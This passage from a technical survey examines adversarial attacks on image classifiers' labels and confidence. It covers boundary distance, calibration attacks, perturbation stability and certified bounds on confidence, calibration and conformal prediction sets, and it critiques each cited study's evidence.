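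$$d = \frac{m}{\lVert w_y-w_j\rVert_2} = \frac{z_y-z_j}{\lVert\nabla_x(z_y-z_j)\rVert_2}.$$

DeepFool treats the network as linear at each step and applies this formula. For an L-infinity budget, the divisor is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries instead of the gradient's Euclidean length.

Confidence depends only on the logits, so it leaves out the slope. The table shows three images for which only two classes matter.

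| Image | Confidence | Logit margin | Slope | Distance to boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 2.2 | 1 | 2.2 |
| B | 0.90 | 2.2 | 10 | 0.22 |
| C | 0.99 | 4.6 | 46 | 0.10 |

Images A and B have the same confidence, but B is ten times closer to the boundary. Image C has the highest confidence and is the closest of all.

A linear classifier with two classes has the same slope everywhere, so confidence ranks images in the same order as distance to the decision boundary. The slope of a deep network varies, so the two rankings can differ. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) calls a network margin-consistent if its logit margin ranks images in the same order as their distance to the boundary. The paper measures how well the two rankings agree with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when they agree on every pair of images and −1 when they disagree on every pair.

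ACE changes the confidence directly, so it can succeed on a network without this property. But the property matters for interpreting the result. If ACE raises an image's confidence and the slope also rises, the image may be no further from the boundary than before.

### Why most measured distances are upper bounds

*Decision boundaries and convex hulls in the feature space* (2022) computes distances in feature space exactly, because the optimisation problem there is convex. The problem isn't convex in pixel space, so researchers usually run an attack and measure the perturbation, which gives only an upper bound on the distance.

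In *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) tightened this bound by working through the linear pieces of a ReLU network. Within one piece, they can solve for the nearest point where the label changes. A large network has too many pieces to check them all, so the method checks 400 or 500, sampling new ones around the closest boundary point found so far. PGD, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack sometimes greatly overestimated the L2 distance to the boundary, especially on networks adversarially trained against L-infinity perturbations.

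### How the distance changes during training

Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, used DeepFool to estimate the distance from images to the decision boundary after every epoch, or pass through the training data. Their main example is a convolutional network trained for 40 epochs on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They averaged the distances over 1,000 random images. Before training, images lay very close to the boundary. The average distance jumped after the first epoch, then fell, never returned to that peak, and was still falling late in training. It was about the same for training and test images. A dense network on MNIST had a similar but smaller decline. Mickisch and colleagues report the same result for CIFAR-10 but include no figures for it.

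Ordinary training usually raises confidence on the training images, so confidence probably rose over most of these epochs while distance fell. This can happen if the slope grows faster than the margin. A rise in confidence therefore does not always mean a greater distance, at least when the network itself is changing.

Within one network, misclassified images were much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, which gives that idea more support. Mickisch and colleagues suggest that the loss pulls the boundary towards misclassified images in order to correct them. Most images that the network got wrong in one epoch were also wrong in the one before, so the boundary had time to approach them. The network usually gave high confidence to both right and wrong answers, so distance may have separated them better than confidence did.

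When PGD images made up half of each training batch, the decline on Fashion-MNIST was much weaker. On MNIST the distance rose during training, and the average L2 distance was nearly twice that of the ordinary network. Mickisch and colleagues take this as evidence that the same architectures have enough capacity to keep the boundary away. But they trained against L-infinity perturbations and measured L2 distance with DeepFool. Croce and colleagues found that standard attacks can overestimate the distance for this combination, so part of the advantage may come from DeepFool failing to find the nearest boundary.

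### Confidence in images that are easy to attack

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, directly compared clean test images' distance from the decision boundary with the networks' confidence. They measured each image's distance with an L2 Carlini–Wagner attack and sorted the images by distance into ten equal groups. The networks were a ResNet-29 on CIFAR-10 (91.4% accurate), a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 (79.2%) and a ResNet-101 on ImageNet (77.7%).

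Average confidence rose with distance from the boundary on all three datasets, which supports Galil and El-Yaniv's description as a statement about averages. But accuracy rose too, and confidence exceeded it in every group. The gap was almost zero for the images furthest from the boundary and generally largest for those near it, where confidence did not fall as much as accuracy. ImageNet was a partial exception, since its group closest to the boundary was fairly well calibrated.

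Images near the boundary also had more variable scores across five separately trained copies of a network. Some of this variation must come from the boundary moving between training runs.

Qin and colleagues grouped images by these distances and trained with softer target probabilities in groups where validation confidence exceeded accuracy. They report better calibration, even on corrupted images. They couldn't have grouped the training images by confidence, because it was close to 100% for all of them, but distance still distinguished them.

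### When stability adds information to confidence

Another way to look for a nearby boundary is to change an image slightly and check whether its label stays the same. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested this with six mild changes: a two-degree rotation, small increases in brightness and contrast, faint noise, slight blur, and JPEG compression. Their consistency score is the average of the share of changes that keep the label and one minus the average shift in confidence.

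They first proved what a flip requires. Let $\Delta$ be the change in the logits. For class $j$ to overtake class $y$, $\Delta_j-\Delta_y$ must be at least the margin $m$, and this difference can't exceed $\sqrt2\,\lVert\Delta\rVert_2$. A flip therefore implies

$$m \le \sqrt2\,\lVert\Delta\rVert_2.$$

For a margin of 1, the logits must move by at least 0.71. Stability can add information about correctness only if, starting from the same logits, right and wrong answers have logits that move by different amounts or in different directions.

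The table gives each score's area under the ROC curve (AUROC), where guessing would get 0.5. For error detection, AUROC is the chance that a random right answer scores above a random wrong one, and for attack detection, the chance that a random clean image scores above a random attacked one.

| Task | Networks | Consistency score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect errors on clean images | Convolutional, only last layer retrained | 0.819 | 0.876 |
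| Detect errors on clean images | Vision transformers, only last layer retrained | 0.855 | 0.891 |
| Detect errors on clean images | Trained fully on CIFAR-10 | 0.904 | 0.920 |
| Detect PGD images, 2 brightness steps | Trained fully on CIFAR-10 | 0.829 | 0.370 |
| Detect PGD images, 4 brightness steps | Trained fully on CIFAR-10 | 0.800 | 0.105 |
| Detect PGD images, 8 brightness steps | Trained fully on CIFAR-10 | 0.726 | 0.023 |

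On clean images, confidence predicted correctness better than stability did in every group of networks, and it needed only one run of the classifier instead of seven. Among images with similar margins, Kalita and Singh found that the size of the logit change predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.515. For mild changes, the margin therefore already contains most of the information about errors that stability can provide. This supports using confidence to rank ordinary images, but it is little evidence about the worst direction an attacker could choose.

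The direction in which an image is moved strongly affects whether its label flips. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, JPEG compression moved images an average L2 distance of 9.3 and flipped 21.7% of the labels. Increasing the brightness moved them farther, by 19.1, but flipped only 2.8%.

Consistency was more useful when the model's confidence was distorted. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, its AUROC for detecting errors was 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the margin's. A combined detector needed labelled examples of similar noise to benefit, and the gain almost vanished when it was trained only on other kinds of corruption.

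The comparison on PGD images makes confidence look like a worse detector than it is. An AUROC of 0.023 means attacked images nearly always had higher confidence than clean ones, so flagging unusually high confidence would score 0.977. That beats the consistency score at 8 brightness steps. Reversing the confidence score also beats it at 4 steps, but not at 2. Kalita and Singh didn't test attacks such as ACE that keep the label, so their results don't show whether a stability check would catch those.

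### How regions withstand random noise

The shape of a region affects how often noise carries an image out of it. Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Classification*, define an image's persistence as the largest standard deviation $\sigma$ of Gaussian noise up to which at least 70% of noisy copies keep the label. They estimate it by repeatedly halving the range of possible noise levels. These are some of their results on MNIST, each averaged over 300 clean and 300 adversarial images:

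| Network | Test accuracy | Persistence, clean | Persistence, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, weak regularisation | 92.1% | 0.93 | 1.68 |
| One layer, strong regularisation | 86.9% | 1.92 | 12.22 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 97.6% | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Convolutional, 32 channels | 99.0% | 0.78 | 0.084 |
| Convolutional, 512 channels | 99.2% | 0.79 | 0.093 |

Clean digits withstood about nine times as much noise as adversarial ones on the convolutional networks. The one-layer networks gave the opposite result, which Bell and colleagues attribute to the very large perturbations needed to fool them. For the ImageNet photographs, all of goldfinches, the average persistence on AlexNet was 0.0155 for clean images and 0.0049 for adversarial ones. On VGG-16, it was 0.0146 and 0.0011.

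These averages don't reveal the boundary's shape, because an adversarial image may simply be closer to the boundary. Bell and colleagues therefore followed the straight line from one goldfinch image to an adversarial version that VGG-16 labelled "indigo bunting". Persistence dropped sharply at the boundary, and they infer that the boundary curves in favour of the goldfinch class.

A short calculation shows how little curvature this takes. Let an image lie a distance $d$ from the boundary. If the boundary is flat, the share of noisy copies that keep the label is $\Phi(d/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function, and persistence is about $1.9d$ on both sides. If the goldfinch region wraps slightly around the bunting region, the shares become approximately

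$$\Phi\!\left(\frac d\sigma+\frac{\sigma T}{2}\right)\ \text{for the goldfinch},\qquad \Phi\!\left(\frac d\sigma-\frac{\sigma T}{2}\right)\ \text{for the bunting},$$

where $T$ adds up the curvature over all directions along the boundary. Take $d=0.1$ and $T=10$. The bunting's persistence falls from 0.19 to 0.10, while the goldfinch's share never drops below 92% at any noise level for which the approximation holds. Spread over 150,527 directions, a total of 10 is an average curvature below 0.0001.

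This supports the picture of thin arms that reach close to photographs of other classes, though the line covers only one pair of images. Kalita and Singh's results support it too. When they changed PGD to favour labels that also survived the six mild changes, its success rate at 4 brightness steps fell from 98% to 6%, so stable wrong labels were much harder to find than wrong labels in general, at least for that attack.

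When still more noise was added to the adversarial goldfinch image, the original class briefly returned before other classes replaced it. Bell and colleagues report that a "background" class, neither the original nor the target, often emerges. This fits the hypothesis that dominant labels fill much of image space, but the evidence covers only very noisy images around these photographs.

They also estimated the angle at which straight lines cross the boundary. Lines to adversarial images crossed at closer to a right angle than lines between two test images, but both kinds tended to cross obliquely. If the boundary is flat, a line that crosses it at 30 degrees is twice as long as the shortest route, which is another reason to treat an attack's distance as an upper bound on the distance to the boundary.

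### Moving one class to a chosen label

*Label Universal Targeted Attack* (Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues, 2019) describes a search for a single perturbation that would make a classifier label nearly every image of one class as another, such as every airship as a school bus, without changing its labels for images of other classes. Each step of the search averages two gradients, one that raises the probability of "school bus" on airship images and one that raises the probability of the correct label on images of other classes.

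They tested ten such changes on four ImageNet networks, using 50 new photographs per class and a limit of 15 brightness steps. The average success rate ranged from 71.0% on Inception-V3 to 86.4% on MobileNet-V2. *Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks* (Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues, 2021) reports between 58% and 65% for an adapted version of an earlier method on the same task.

The attack also gave the target label to between 24% and 37% of images from the other classes. On a face recogniser the figure was only 1.9%, perhaps because the faces filled most of each picture and left little background for the attack to exploit.

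When their size was not limited, the perturbations developed visible features of the target class. Repeated runs produced different patterns with similar features. These results support the explanation that some labels dominate because the network treats the perturbation itself as an object of the target class, and weaken the explanation that they dominate because their regions are large.

In 2019, Akhtar and colleagues also used the unlimited attack to compare regions on MobileNet-V2. They measured the L2 size needed to move 95% of one class's training images into another class. The table averages their figures over the four other classes, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

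| Class | Average size to leave it | Average size to enter it |
|---|---|---|
| Airship | 15.1 | 20.4 |
| Space shuttle | 17.8 | 21.3 |
| Lifeboat | 20.9 | 20.2 |
| Steam locomotive | 21.5 | 19.5 |
| School bus | 25.8 | 19.8 |

They infer from these differences that the airship region is a compact blob and the school bus region is flat and widely spread. Airship photographs may just resemble one another more, so that one perturbation works on most of them. This explanation is simpler and fits the averages at least as well. A widely spread region should be easier to enter, but the perturbation size depends mostly on the class the images leave and hardly at all on the one they enter. The sizes are also upper bounds, since a better search might find smaller perturbations.

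Before reaching the target, the most common label usually changed to other kinds of vehicle. The exceptions occurred when the target was "school bus". Akhtar and colleagues took the pattern as a sign that the regions of similar classes lie close together.

### Images at an exact tie

Most attacks stop somewhere beyond the boundary. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) instead computes a flip point, an image on which two classes tie for first place. The closest flip point between classes $i$ and $j$ solves

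$$\min_{\hat x}\lVert\hat x-x\rVert_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad p_i(\hat x)=p_j(\hat x)\ge p_k(\hat x)\ \text{for every other class }k.$$

The problem is non-convex, so no solver is guaranteed to find the closest point, and these distances are upper bounds too. Several algorithms almost always reached the same answer, and one type found a closer point for fewer than 5% of the images. The flip points were also closer than linear approximations indicated, so dividing the margin by the slope can overestimate the distance in a real network.

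*Interpreting Neural Networks Using Flip Points* (2019) studies two networks, each trained on 30,000 MNIST digits. For every training image, it compares the flip points between the predicted class and each of the other nine. When a network misclassified a digit, the flip point for the correct class was always the closest or tied for closest. This supports the interpretation of DeepFool's top-two swaps in which the nearest region usually belongs to the next most plausible class for the image.

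The same paper argues that distance to a flip point is a better measure of confidence than softmax. It also finds that images near the boundary are especially useful for training, since a network trained on a subset of the images furthest from their flip points reached only 90.6% test accuracy. Both findings come from images of digits and might not hold for photographs with 1,000 classes.

### When the order of a sum decides the label

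In exact arithmetic, a boundary has no thickness. A computer rounds after each addition, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the last digits of the sum. In double precision, $(0.1+0.2)+0.3$ gives 0.6000000000000001, while $0.1+(0.2+0.3)$ gives 0.6. Graphics processors often add numbers in whatever order the parallel calculations finish.

Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, showed that adding the same numbers in a different order can change labels without any change to the input. They used a linear classifier with 1,000 inputs and points exactly on its boundary, where the score should be zero. Reordering the sum moved the score by up to about $3\times10^{-9}$ either way, and the score moved by up to $0.9\times10^{-9}$ in 1,000 real runs on an H100 processor. An attacker could influence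 the order by running matrix multiplications on the same processor. For points close enough to the boundary, this produced the attacker's chosen label at least 82.7% of the time.

They also tested graph neural networks and report that accuracy fell by up to 4.6%. In that setting, the average number of correct answers out of 500 fell from 316 to 303, a relative drop of 4.1%. Results varied between the 100 trained networks by about this much or more.

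The study includes no image classifiers, but a rough estimate suggests that ordinary photographs are safe in single precision. Reordering might shift a logit near 10 by about 0.00001. If margins are spread evenly between 0 and 10, about one photograph in a million has a margin that small.

Attacked images can be closer to the decision boundary. The underconfidence attack of Obadinma and colleagues stops when the top two probabilities differ by less than 0.01, which is a logit margin of about 0.02 if those two classes share nearly all the probability. That margin is far above the rounding error in single precision. In half precision, neighbouring logit values near 10 are about 0.008 apart, so adding numbers in a different order could plausibly change some of those labels. At a flip point the margin is zero, and either label can result even in double precision.

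## What can be proved about confidence and prediction sets under attack

Most certificates for image classifiers prove only that no perturbation up to a certain size, the certified radius, can change the label. Within that radius, the confidence can lie anywhere between $1/K$ and 1 for $K$ classes, because the label depends only on which class scores highest. A two-class network that gave "cat" a probability of 0.51 on every image would have an unlimited certified radius, and so would one that always gave it 0.99.

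A label certificate doesn't protect calibration either. With or without one, an attacker who keeps every label fixed can push the ECE of a $K$-class classifier with accuracy $q$ towards a maximum of $1-q/K$, which is 0.91 for a ten-class network with 90% accuracy.

### Bounding confidence with random noise

Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier out of an existing network. In the form described in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), it adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common label. If that label gets a share $p$ of the votes, and $p$ is more than half, no perturbation with an L2 size below

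$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the result, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.95$, the radius is 0.82 for pixel values between 0 and 1.

In this vote, a copy labelled at 51% confidence counts as much as one labelled at 99%, as Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, point out. They average the confidences instead of the votes. Suppose the average confidence in "cat" is 0.80, $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the attacker can move the image by an L2 distance of 0.25. The bound follows in four steps:

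1. The noisy copies of the attacked image form the same cloud as those of the clean image, with its centre moved by 0.25, or half a standard deviation.
2. In the worst case, the network's confidence in "cat" is 1 in one region of image space and 0 everywhere else. The region must contain 80% of the clean cloud, since the average is 0.80.
3. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, the region that loses most when the cloud moves is a half-space with its flat edge at right angles to the move.
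4. That edge lies $\Phi^{-1}(0.80) = 0.84$ standard deviations from the clean centre and 0.34 from the new one. The region therefore contains $\Phi(0.34)$, or 63%, of the new cloud.

The smoothed confidence can't fall below 0.63. The same argument in the other direction gives an upper limit of 0.91. For an average confidence $p$ the two limits are

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac R\sigma\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) + \frac R\sigma\right).$$

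Real confidences are rarely all 0 or 1, so Kumar and colleagues tighten the bound by using the whole distribution of confidences. Suppose half the noisy copies have a confidence of 0.7 and the other half 0.9. Under attack, all copies still have at least 0.7, but the share with 0.9 can fall from 50% to $\Phi(-0.5)$, or 31%. The average confidence is then at least $0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.31 = 0.76$. In practice these shares must be estimated, which lowers the bound to about 0.74 with 100,000 noisy copies and a 0.1% chance of error.

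The distribution can matter a lot. In the extreme case where every noisy copy has a confidence of exactly 0.55, the average can't change, but the bound based on the average alone allows it to fall below one half after a move of just 0.06.

The ACE attack's budget of 0.13 brightness steps amounts to an L2 distance of at most 0.19 on an ImageNet photograph. On ordinary networks, ACE used this budget to make confidence a worse guide to correctness than a random ordering. With smoothing at $\sigma = 0.5$, a perturbation of that size can change the smoothed confidence by at most 0.15. That could still rank many wrong answers above right ones in confidence, so the certificate limits this kind of attack but doesn't rule it out.

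### From single confidences to calibration

Bounds on individual confidences don't directly give a bound on calibration, which is a property of a whole set of predictions. Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, start from smoothed networks with certified labels and a certified range for each confidence, from $l_n$ to $u_n$. They first bound the Brier score, the average of $(c_n - z_n)^2$, where $z_n$ is the confidence and $c_n$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The attacker can't change any $c_n$, so the worst case gives every right answer its lowest confidence and every wrong answer its highest:

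$$\frac1N\left(\sum_{\text{right}} (1-l_n)^2 + \sum_{\text{wrong}} u_n^2\right)$$

The ECE has no such simple formula, because errors in the same bin can cancel. In an example with three equal-width bins and two images, one image is classified correctly with a confidence between 0.60 and 0.80, and the other incorrectly with a confidence between 0.50 and 0.64. The Brier score is worst when the confidences are 0.60 and 0.64. Both are then in the middle bin, where underconfidence and overconfidence mostly cancel, and the ECE is only 0.12. If the attacker instead raises the confidence of the correct prediction to 0.67, that prediction moves to the top bin and the ECE rises to 0.485.

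An attacker therefore has to choose a bin for each image as well as a confidence. Emde and colleagues write this as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem with both whole-number and continuous variables:

$$\max_{a,\,z}\ \frac1N \sum_{m=1}^{M}\Bigl|\sum_{n=1}^{N} a_{n,m}\,(c_n - z_{n,m})\Bigr|$$

Here $a_{n,m}$ is 1 if image $n$ goes into bin $m$ and 0 otherwise. Each image must go into exactly one bin, and its confidence must lie within both the certified range and the bin's edges.

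The solver, ADMM, alternates between updating the bins and the confidences. It found ECEs up to about 0.2 higher than those found by gradient ascent on a smoothed version of the ECE. But ADMM is not guaranteed to find the maximum, and any lower value is not an upper bound, so the paper calls the result an approximate certificate.

The ECE can never exceed the square root of the Brier score, so the Brier bound limits how far the solver's value can fall below the true maximum ECE. For one CIFAR-10 network at a radius of 1, the solver's value was 0.646 and the certified Brier score was 0.465, which has a square root of 0.682. The true maximum within the certified ranges is therefore between 0.646 and 0.682. The check is much weaker at a radius of 0.05, where it places the maximum for another network between 0.11 and 0.30.

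### What calibration attacks achieved

Emde and colleagues also ran attacks that extend ACE with PGD. On a normally trained ResNet-50, changes of up to 2 brightness steps raised the calibration error on ImageNet from 0.037 to 0.472 without changing any predicted label. On an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the strongest attack raised the error from 0.090 to 0.135. Raising the confidence in every prediction cut this second network's calibration error to 0.009, because the network had been underconfident. Several of the networks that Obadinma and colleagues attacked had also been underconfident.

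None of these attacks targeted a smoothed network, so nobody has measured the gap between attack and bound on the same model. A rough comparison suggests the gap could be large. Changing every value by 2 brightness steps moves an ImageNet photograph by an L2 distance of 3.0. At that radius, the approximate worst-case ECE of two smoothed ImageNet networks was 0.81 and 0.83, about six times the 0.135 that the attack achieved on the adversarially trained network. Some of this difference must come from differences between the networks, and an L2 attacker could also concentrate the changes on fewer pixels.

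Smoothing also lowers accuracy. At a radius of 0.05, the share of ImageNet test images whose predicted label was both correct and certified was 66% with $\sigma = 0.25$, 58% with $\sigma = 0.5$ and at most 43% with $\sigma = 1$. The calibration bounds cover only predictions with a certified label, so as the radius grows, they apply to a smaller and easier part of the test set.

### Training for certified calibration

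In adversarial calibration training, each step perturbs the images to worsen either the Brier score or the approximate worst-case ECE, then trains the network on the perturbed images with the usual cross-entropy loss. Emde and colleagues applied it for ten epochs to smoothed networks that had already been adversarially trained. The table shows the lowest approximate worst-case ECE on CIFAR-10 among networks within three percentage points of the best certified accuracy.

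| Training | Radius 0.05 | Radius 0.20 | Radius 0.50 | Radius 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.109 | 0.278 | 0.493 | 0.564 |
| Further adversarial training | 0.100 | 0.272 | 0.427 | 0.517 |
| Against the Brier score | 0.100 | 0.271 | 0.413 | 0.521 |
| Against the ECE | 0.101 | 0.272 | 0.422 | 0.471 |

As the control in the second row shows, more of the ordinary adversarial training accounts for most of the improvement at a radius of 0.5 and about half of it at a radius of 1. Training against the ECE has a clear advantage only at the largest radius, where it still leaves a bound of 0.47. It also helped at large radii on FashionMNIST, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (images of house numbers), but on ImageNet the gains were only one or two percentage points.

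Certified accuracy and certified calibration improved together at small radii, but at large radii one improved as the other worsened. Emde and colleagues suggest that a large margin over the second-ranked class makes a label easier to certify but can also make the network overconfident. They leave the cause for future work.

### Bin-by-bin bounds for medical images

Smoothing requires thousands of runs per image and replaces the original classifier. *CalCErt* instead describes a bound for an existing network, with no retraining. For each confidence bin $k$, it limits the gap between accuracy and mean confidence under attack to

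$$\mathrm{Cal}_k + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2m_k}} + L_k R.$$

The first term is the gap on clean images. The second allows for sampling error with $m_k$ images and an error probability $\alpha$ of 5%. The third allows for changes in the confidence under attack, where the Lipschitz constant $L_k$ limits how much the confidence can change per unit of distance. With a clean gap of 0.05, 200 images, a Lipschitz constant of 1 and a radius of 0.1, the bound is $0.05 + 0.096 + 0.1$, about 0.25. The bound applies only to images whose confidence is too far from the bin's edges to leave the bin.

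This is not a strict proof, because the method estimates the Lipschitz constant from the slope at each image without checking the slope nearby. For example, the two-pixel score $a + 50b^2$ has a slope of 1 at an original picture with $b = 0$, so the method would allow for a change of at most 0.1 within a radius of 0.1. But moving $b$ by 0.1 changes the score by 0.5.

Label flips are another gap, because the second term covers only sampling error. Unless a bin is above 0.5, a label can change while its probability stays inside the bin, which would change the accuracy.

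The tests used 11 tasks from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images, with a radius of 0.1. Even on a greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels, a change of that size, if spread evenly, shifts each pixel by less than one brightness step. On the eight tasks whose calibration and test images were alike, the bound held in 90% to 99% of bins. Under FGSM and PGD, it held in 90% and 91% of bins for two vision transformers, below the 95% implied by the chosen error probability.

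The bound was also loose, differing from the measured miscalibration on those two transformers by 0.32 to 0.50 on average. Two simpler methods, which use the miscalibration on perturbed images as the bound, gave bounds that were closer to the measured values but held in fewer than half the bins. Part of *CalCErt*'s higher success rate must come from setting a higher bound. On three organ datasets whose test images differed from the calibration images, its bound for a ResNet-18 held in only 23% to 57% of bins.

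### The range of entropy an attacker can reach

*On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* combines a theoretical argument with attack experiments. It defines the uncertainty span of an image as the range of entropy an attacker can produce within the budget:

$$\Bigl[\ \min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} H(x+\delta),\ \ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} H(x+\delta)\ \Bigr]$$

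The lower end corresponds to an overconfidence attack and the upper end to an underconfidence attack. (The preprint's formulas appear to swap the minimum and maximum relative to its text.) The researchers estimate both ends with 150 steps of PGD, which may miss the true extremes, so the measured span can be too narrow but not too wide.

They argue that adversarial training narrows the span. Suppose there are two classes and pictures like this one are cats with probability $z$. With unlimited data, ordinary training leads the network to output $z$. Now let an attacker shift the output by $\beta$ against whichever label is right. If the network outputs $a$ on the clean image, the training loss is

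$$-z\log(a-\beta) - (1-z)\log(1-a-\beta),$$

which is lowest at $a = z - \beta(2z-1)$. With $z = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the network outputs 0.74 instead of 0.90, and its entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.57. Adversarial training therefore makes the network less confident on clean images.

The rest of the argument is informal. The upper end of the span should fall because decision boundaries become harder to reach. Higher starting entropy should also make it harder for an attacker to reach any particular low value.

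But higher entropy before the attack also gives an attacker more room to lower it. In the example, an attacker who raises the output from 0.74 to 0.94 lowers the entropy by 0.35, more than the total entropy of the ordinary network's output. The theorem does not prove that the span shrinks. It concerns only clean images, treats $\beta$ as fixed, and assumes two classes and training that reaches an equilibrium.

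### What a narrow range costs

The experiments covered 23 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with 15 for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet. The budget was 8 brightness steps on CIFAR-10 and 4 on ImageNet. Excluding one network whose architecture makes gradient attacks unreliable, the mean span on CIFAR-10 ranged from 0.34 to 0.92, out of a possible 2.30. On ImageNet it ranged from 1.35 to 2.27, out of a possible 6.91.

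These spans are well below the maximum, but the comparison includes no undefended networks, so it can't show how much adversarial training narrowed them. Networks with higher accuracy under attack tended to have narrower spans, though the link was loose, with a rank correlation of about 0.44 on CIFAR-10 (excluding the unreliable network) and 0.55 on ImageNet. The table shows five of the CIFAR-10 networks. A positive value in the last two columns means the network is underconfident.

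| Network | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Mean span | Accuracy minus confidence, clean | Accuracy minus confidence, overconfidence attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 85.7% | 52.5% | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.3% | 71.1% | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 88.7% | 66.1% | 0.56 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| ResNet-50 | 87.0% | 49.3% | 0.82 | 0.09 | −0.06 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 93.7% | 63.9% | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.04 |

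The ResNet-18 has the narrowest span in the table, but without any attack it is right 86% of the time with an average confidence of about 47%. This gap of 0.39 is larger than the ECE of 0.361 that an underconfidence attack produced on an undefended ResNet-50 with Caltech-101. A user who relied on this network's confidence would review many correct predictions unnecessarily.

Temperature scaling can also narrow the span without improving a network. Dividing all logits by 100 pushes every entropy close to its maximum and the span close to zero. A more informative measure would compare the span with the difference in entropy between right and wrong answers.

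A test of ordering avoids this problem. For six WideResNets, the researchers mixed CIFAR-10 images with images from unfamiliar CIFAR-100 classes and used entropy to tell them apart. They then lowered the entropy of the unfamiliar images with a budget of 8 brightness steps. On five networks, the AUROC fell from 0.82–0.84 to 0.64–0.68, still better than guessing. On the sixth, which had the widest span in the table, it fell from 0.84 to 0.35.

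### Restoring coverage with bounded scores

For prediction sets, a bound on how far an attack can change the scores restores the coverage guarantee. In the earlier example with nine calibration images, the set contained every class with a probability of at least 0.30, which gave 80% coverage on clean images. Suppose these are smoothed probabilities. An attacker with a budget of half a standard deviation can lower a probability of 0.30 to no less than $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(0.30) - 0.5)$, or about 0.15. If the user lowers the cut-off to 0.15, every right label that would have been in the clean set is also in the attacked set, so coverage stays at 80% or more under any attack within the budget.

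| Budget | Cut-off | Set for the clean cat picture |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | {cat} |
| $0.5\sigma$ | 0.15 | {cat, fox} |
| $1\sigma$ | 0.06 | {cat, fox, dog} |

Unlike the calibration on attacked images that Qian and Xing tested, this guarantee doesn't require guessing which attack will be used. However, it requires larger prediction sets for every image, attacked or not.

*Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024) makes the prediction sets smaller by using the whole distribution of noisy scores, as Kumar and colleagues do for confidence. An earlier method, RSCP, used only the average and didn't allow for sampling error. On CIFAR-10, coverage under PGD stayed above the target for both methods. Once Zargarbashi and colleagues corrected for sampling error, RSCP's sets grew to almost all ten classes at large radii, while the newer method's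 sets stayed much smaller.

An attacker may also tamper with the calibration images, which no choice of cut-off on the test images can detect. Changing the label of one calibration image, out of 100 to 150, lowered the coverage of ordinary CIFAR-10 prediction sets from 89.7% to 87.2%. A cut-off chosen for the worst such change raised coverage to 90.0% and increased the average set size from 1.41 labels to 1.58. Protecting against small changes to every calibration image required larger sets, averaging 3.17 labels at an L2 radius of 0.12 and 7.32 at 0.25.

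These methods used 10,000 noisy copies per image. In *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025) record only whether each noisy score exceeds a threshold. One certificate then works for every image, and the prediction sets are smaller even with only about 150 copies per image on CIFAR-10. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) uses only one noisy copy. In its tests, ordinary prediction sets lost coverage under PGD attacks. Sets built from noisy copies lost less coverage even when they were not enlarged, but only the enlarged sets have the guarantee.

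### Lipschitz networks and the size of the sets

*Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* dispenses with noise. It uses networks whose design limits how fast any output can change. If the network's Lipschitz constant is $L_n$ and that of the score function is $L_s$, then

$$|s(x+\delta, y) - s(x,y)| \le L_n L_s\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2.$$

The score is one minus the sigmoid of the class's logit divided by a temperature $T$, so its Lipschitz constant with respect to the logit is $L_s = 1/(4T)$. If the network's Lipschitz constant is $L_n = 1$, then with $T = 0.1$ and a budget of 0.02, no score can move by more than 0.05. This bound is proved because, unlike the slope in *CalCErt*, the Lipschitz constants hold everywhere in image space. Computing the bound takes one run of the network.

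On ImageNet, with a target of 90% coverage and an L2 budget of 0.02, the sets held 111 labels on average. The method of Zargarbashi and colleagues, using 1,024 noisy copies per image, returned all 1,000 labels and took 7.9 seconds per image, compared with 0.012 seconds for the first method. Even 111 labels is far too many for most uses, and the budget is tiny. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 photograph, it changes each pixel value by about a hundredth of a brightness step.

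The Lipschitz sets contained the right label for 97.4% of test images. Part of the excess over 90% would be lost under attack, and part comes from looseness in the bound, but the experiment doesn't separate the two.

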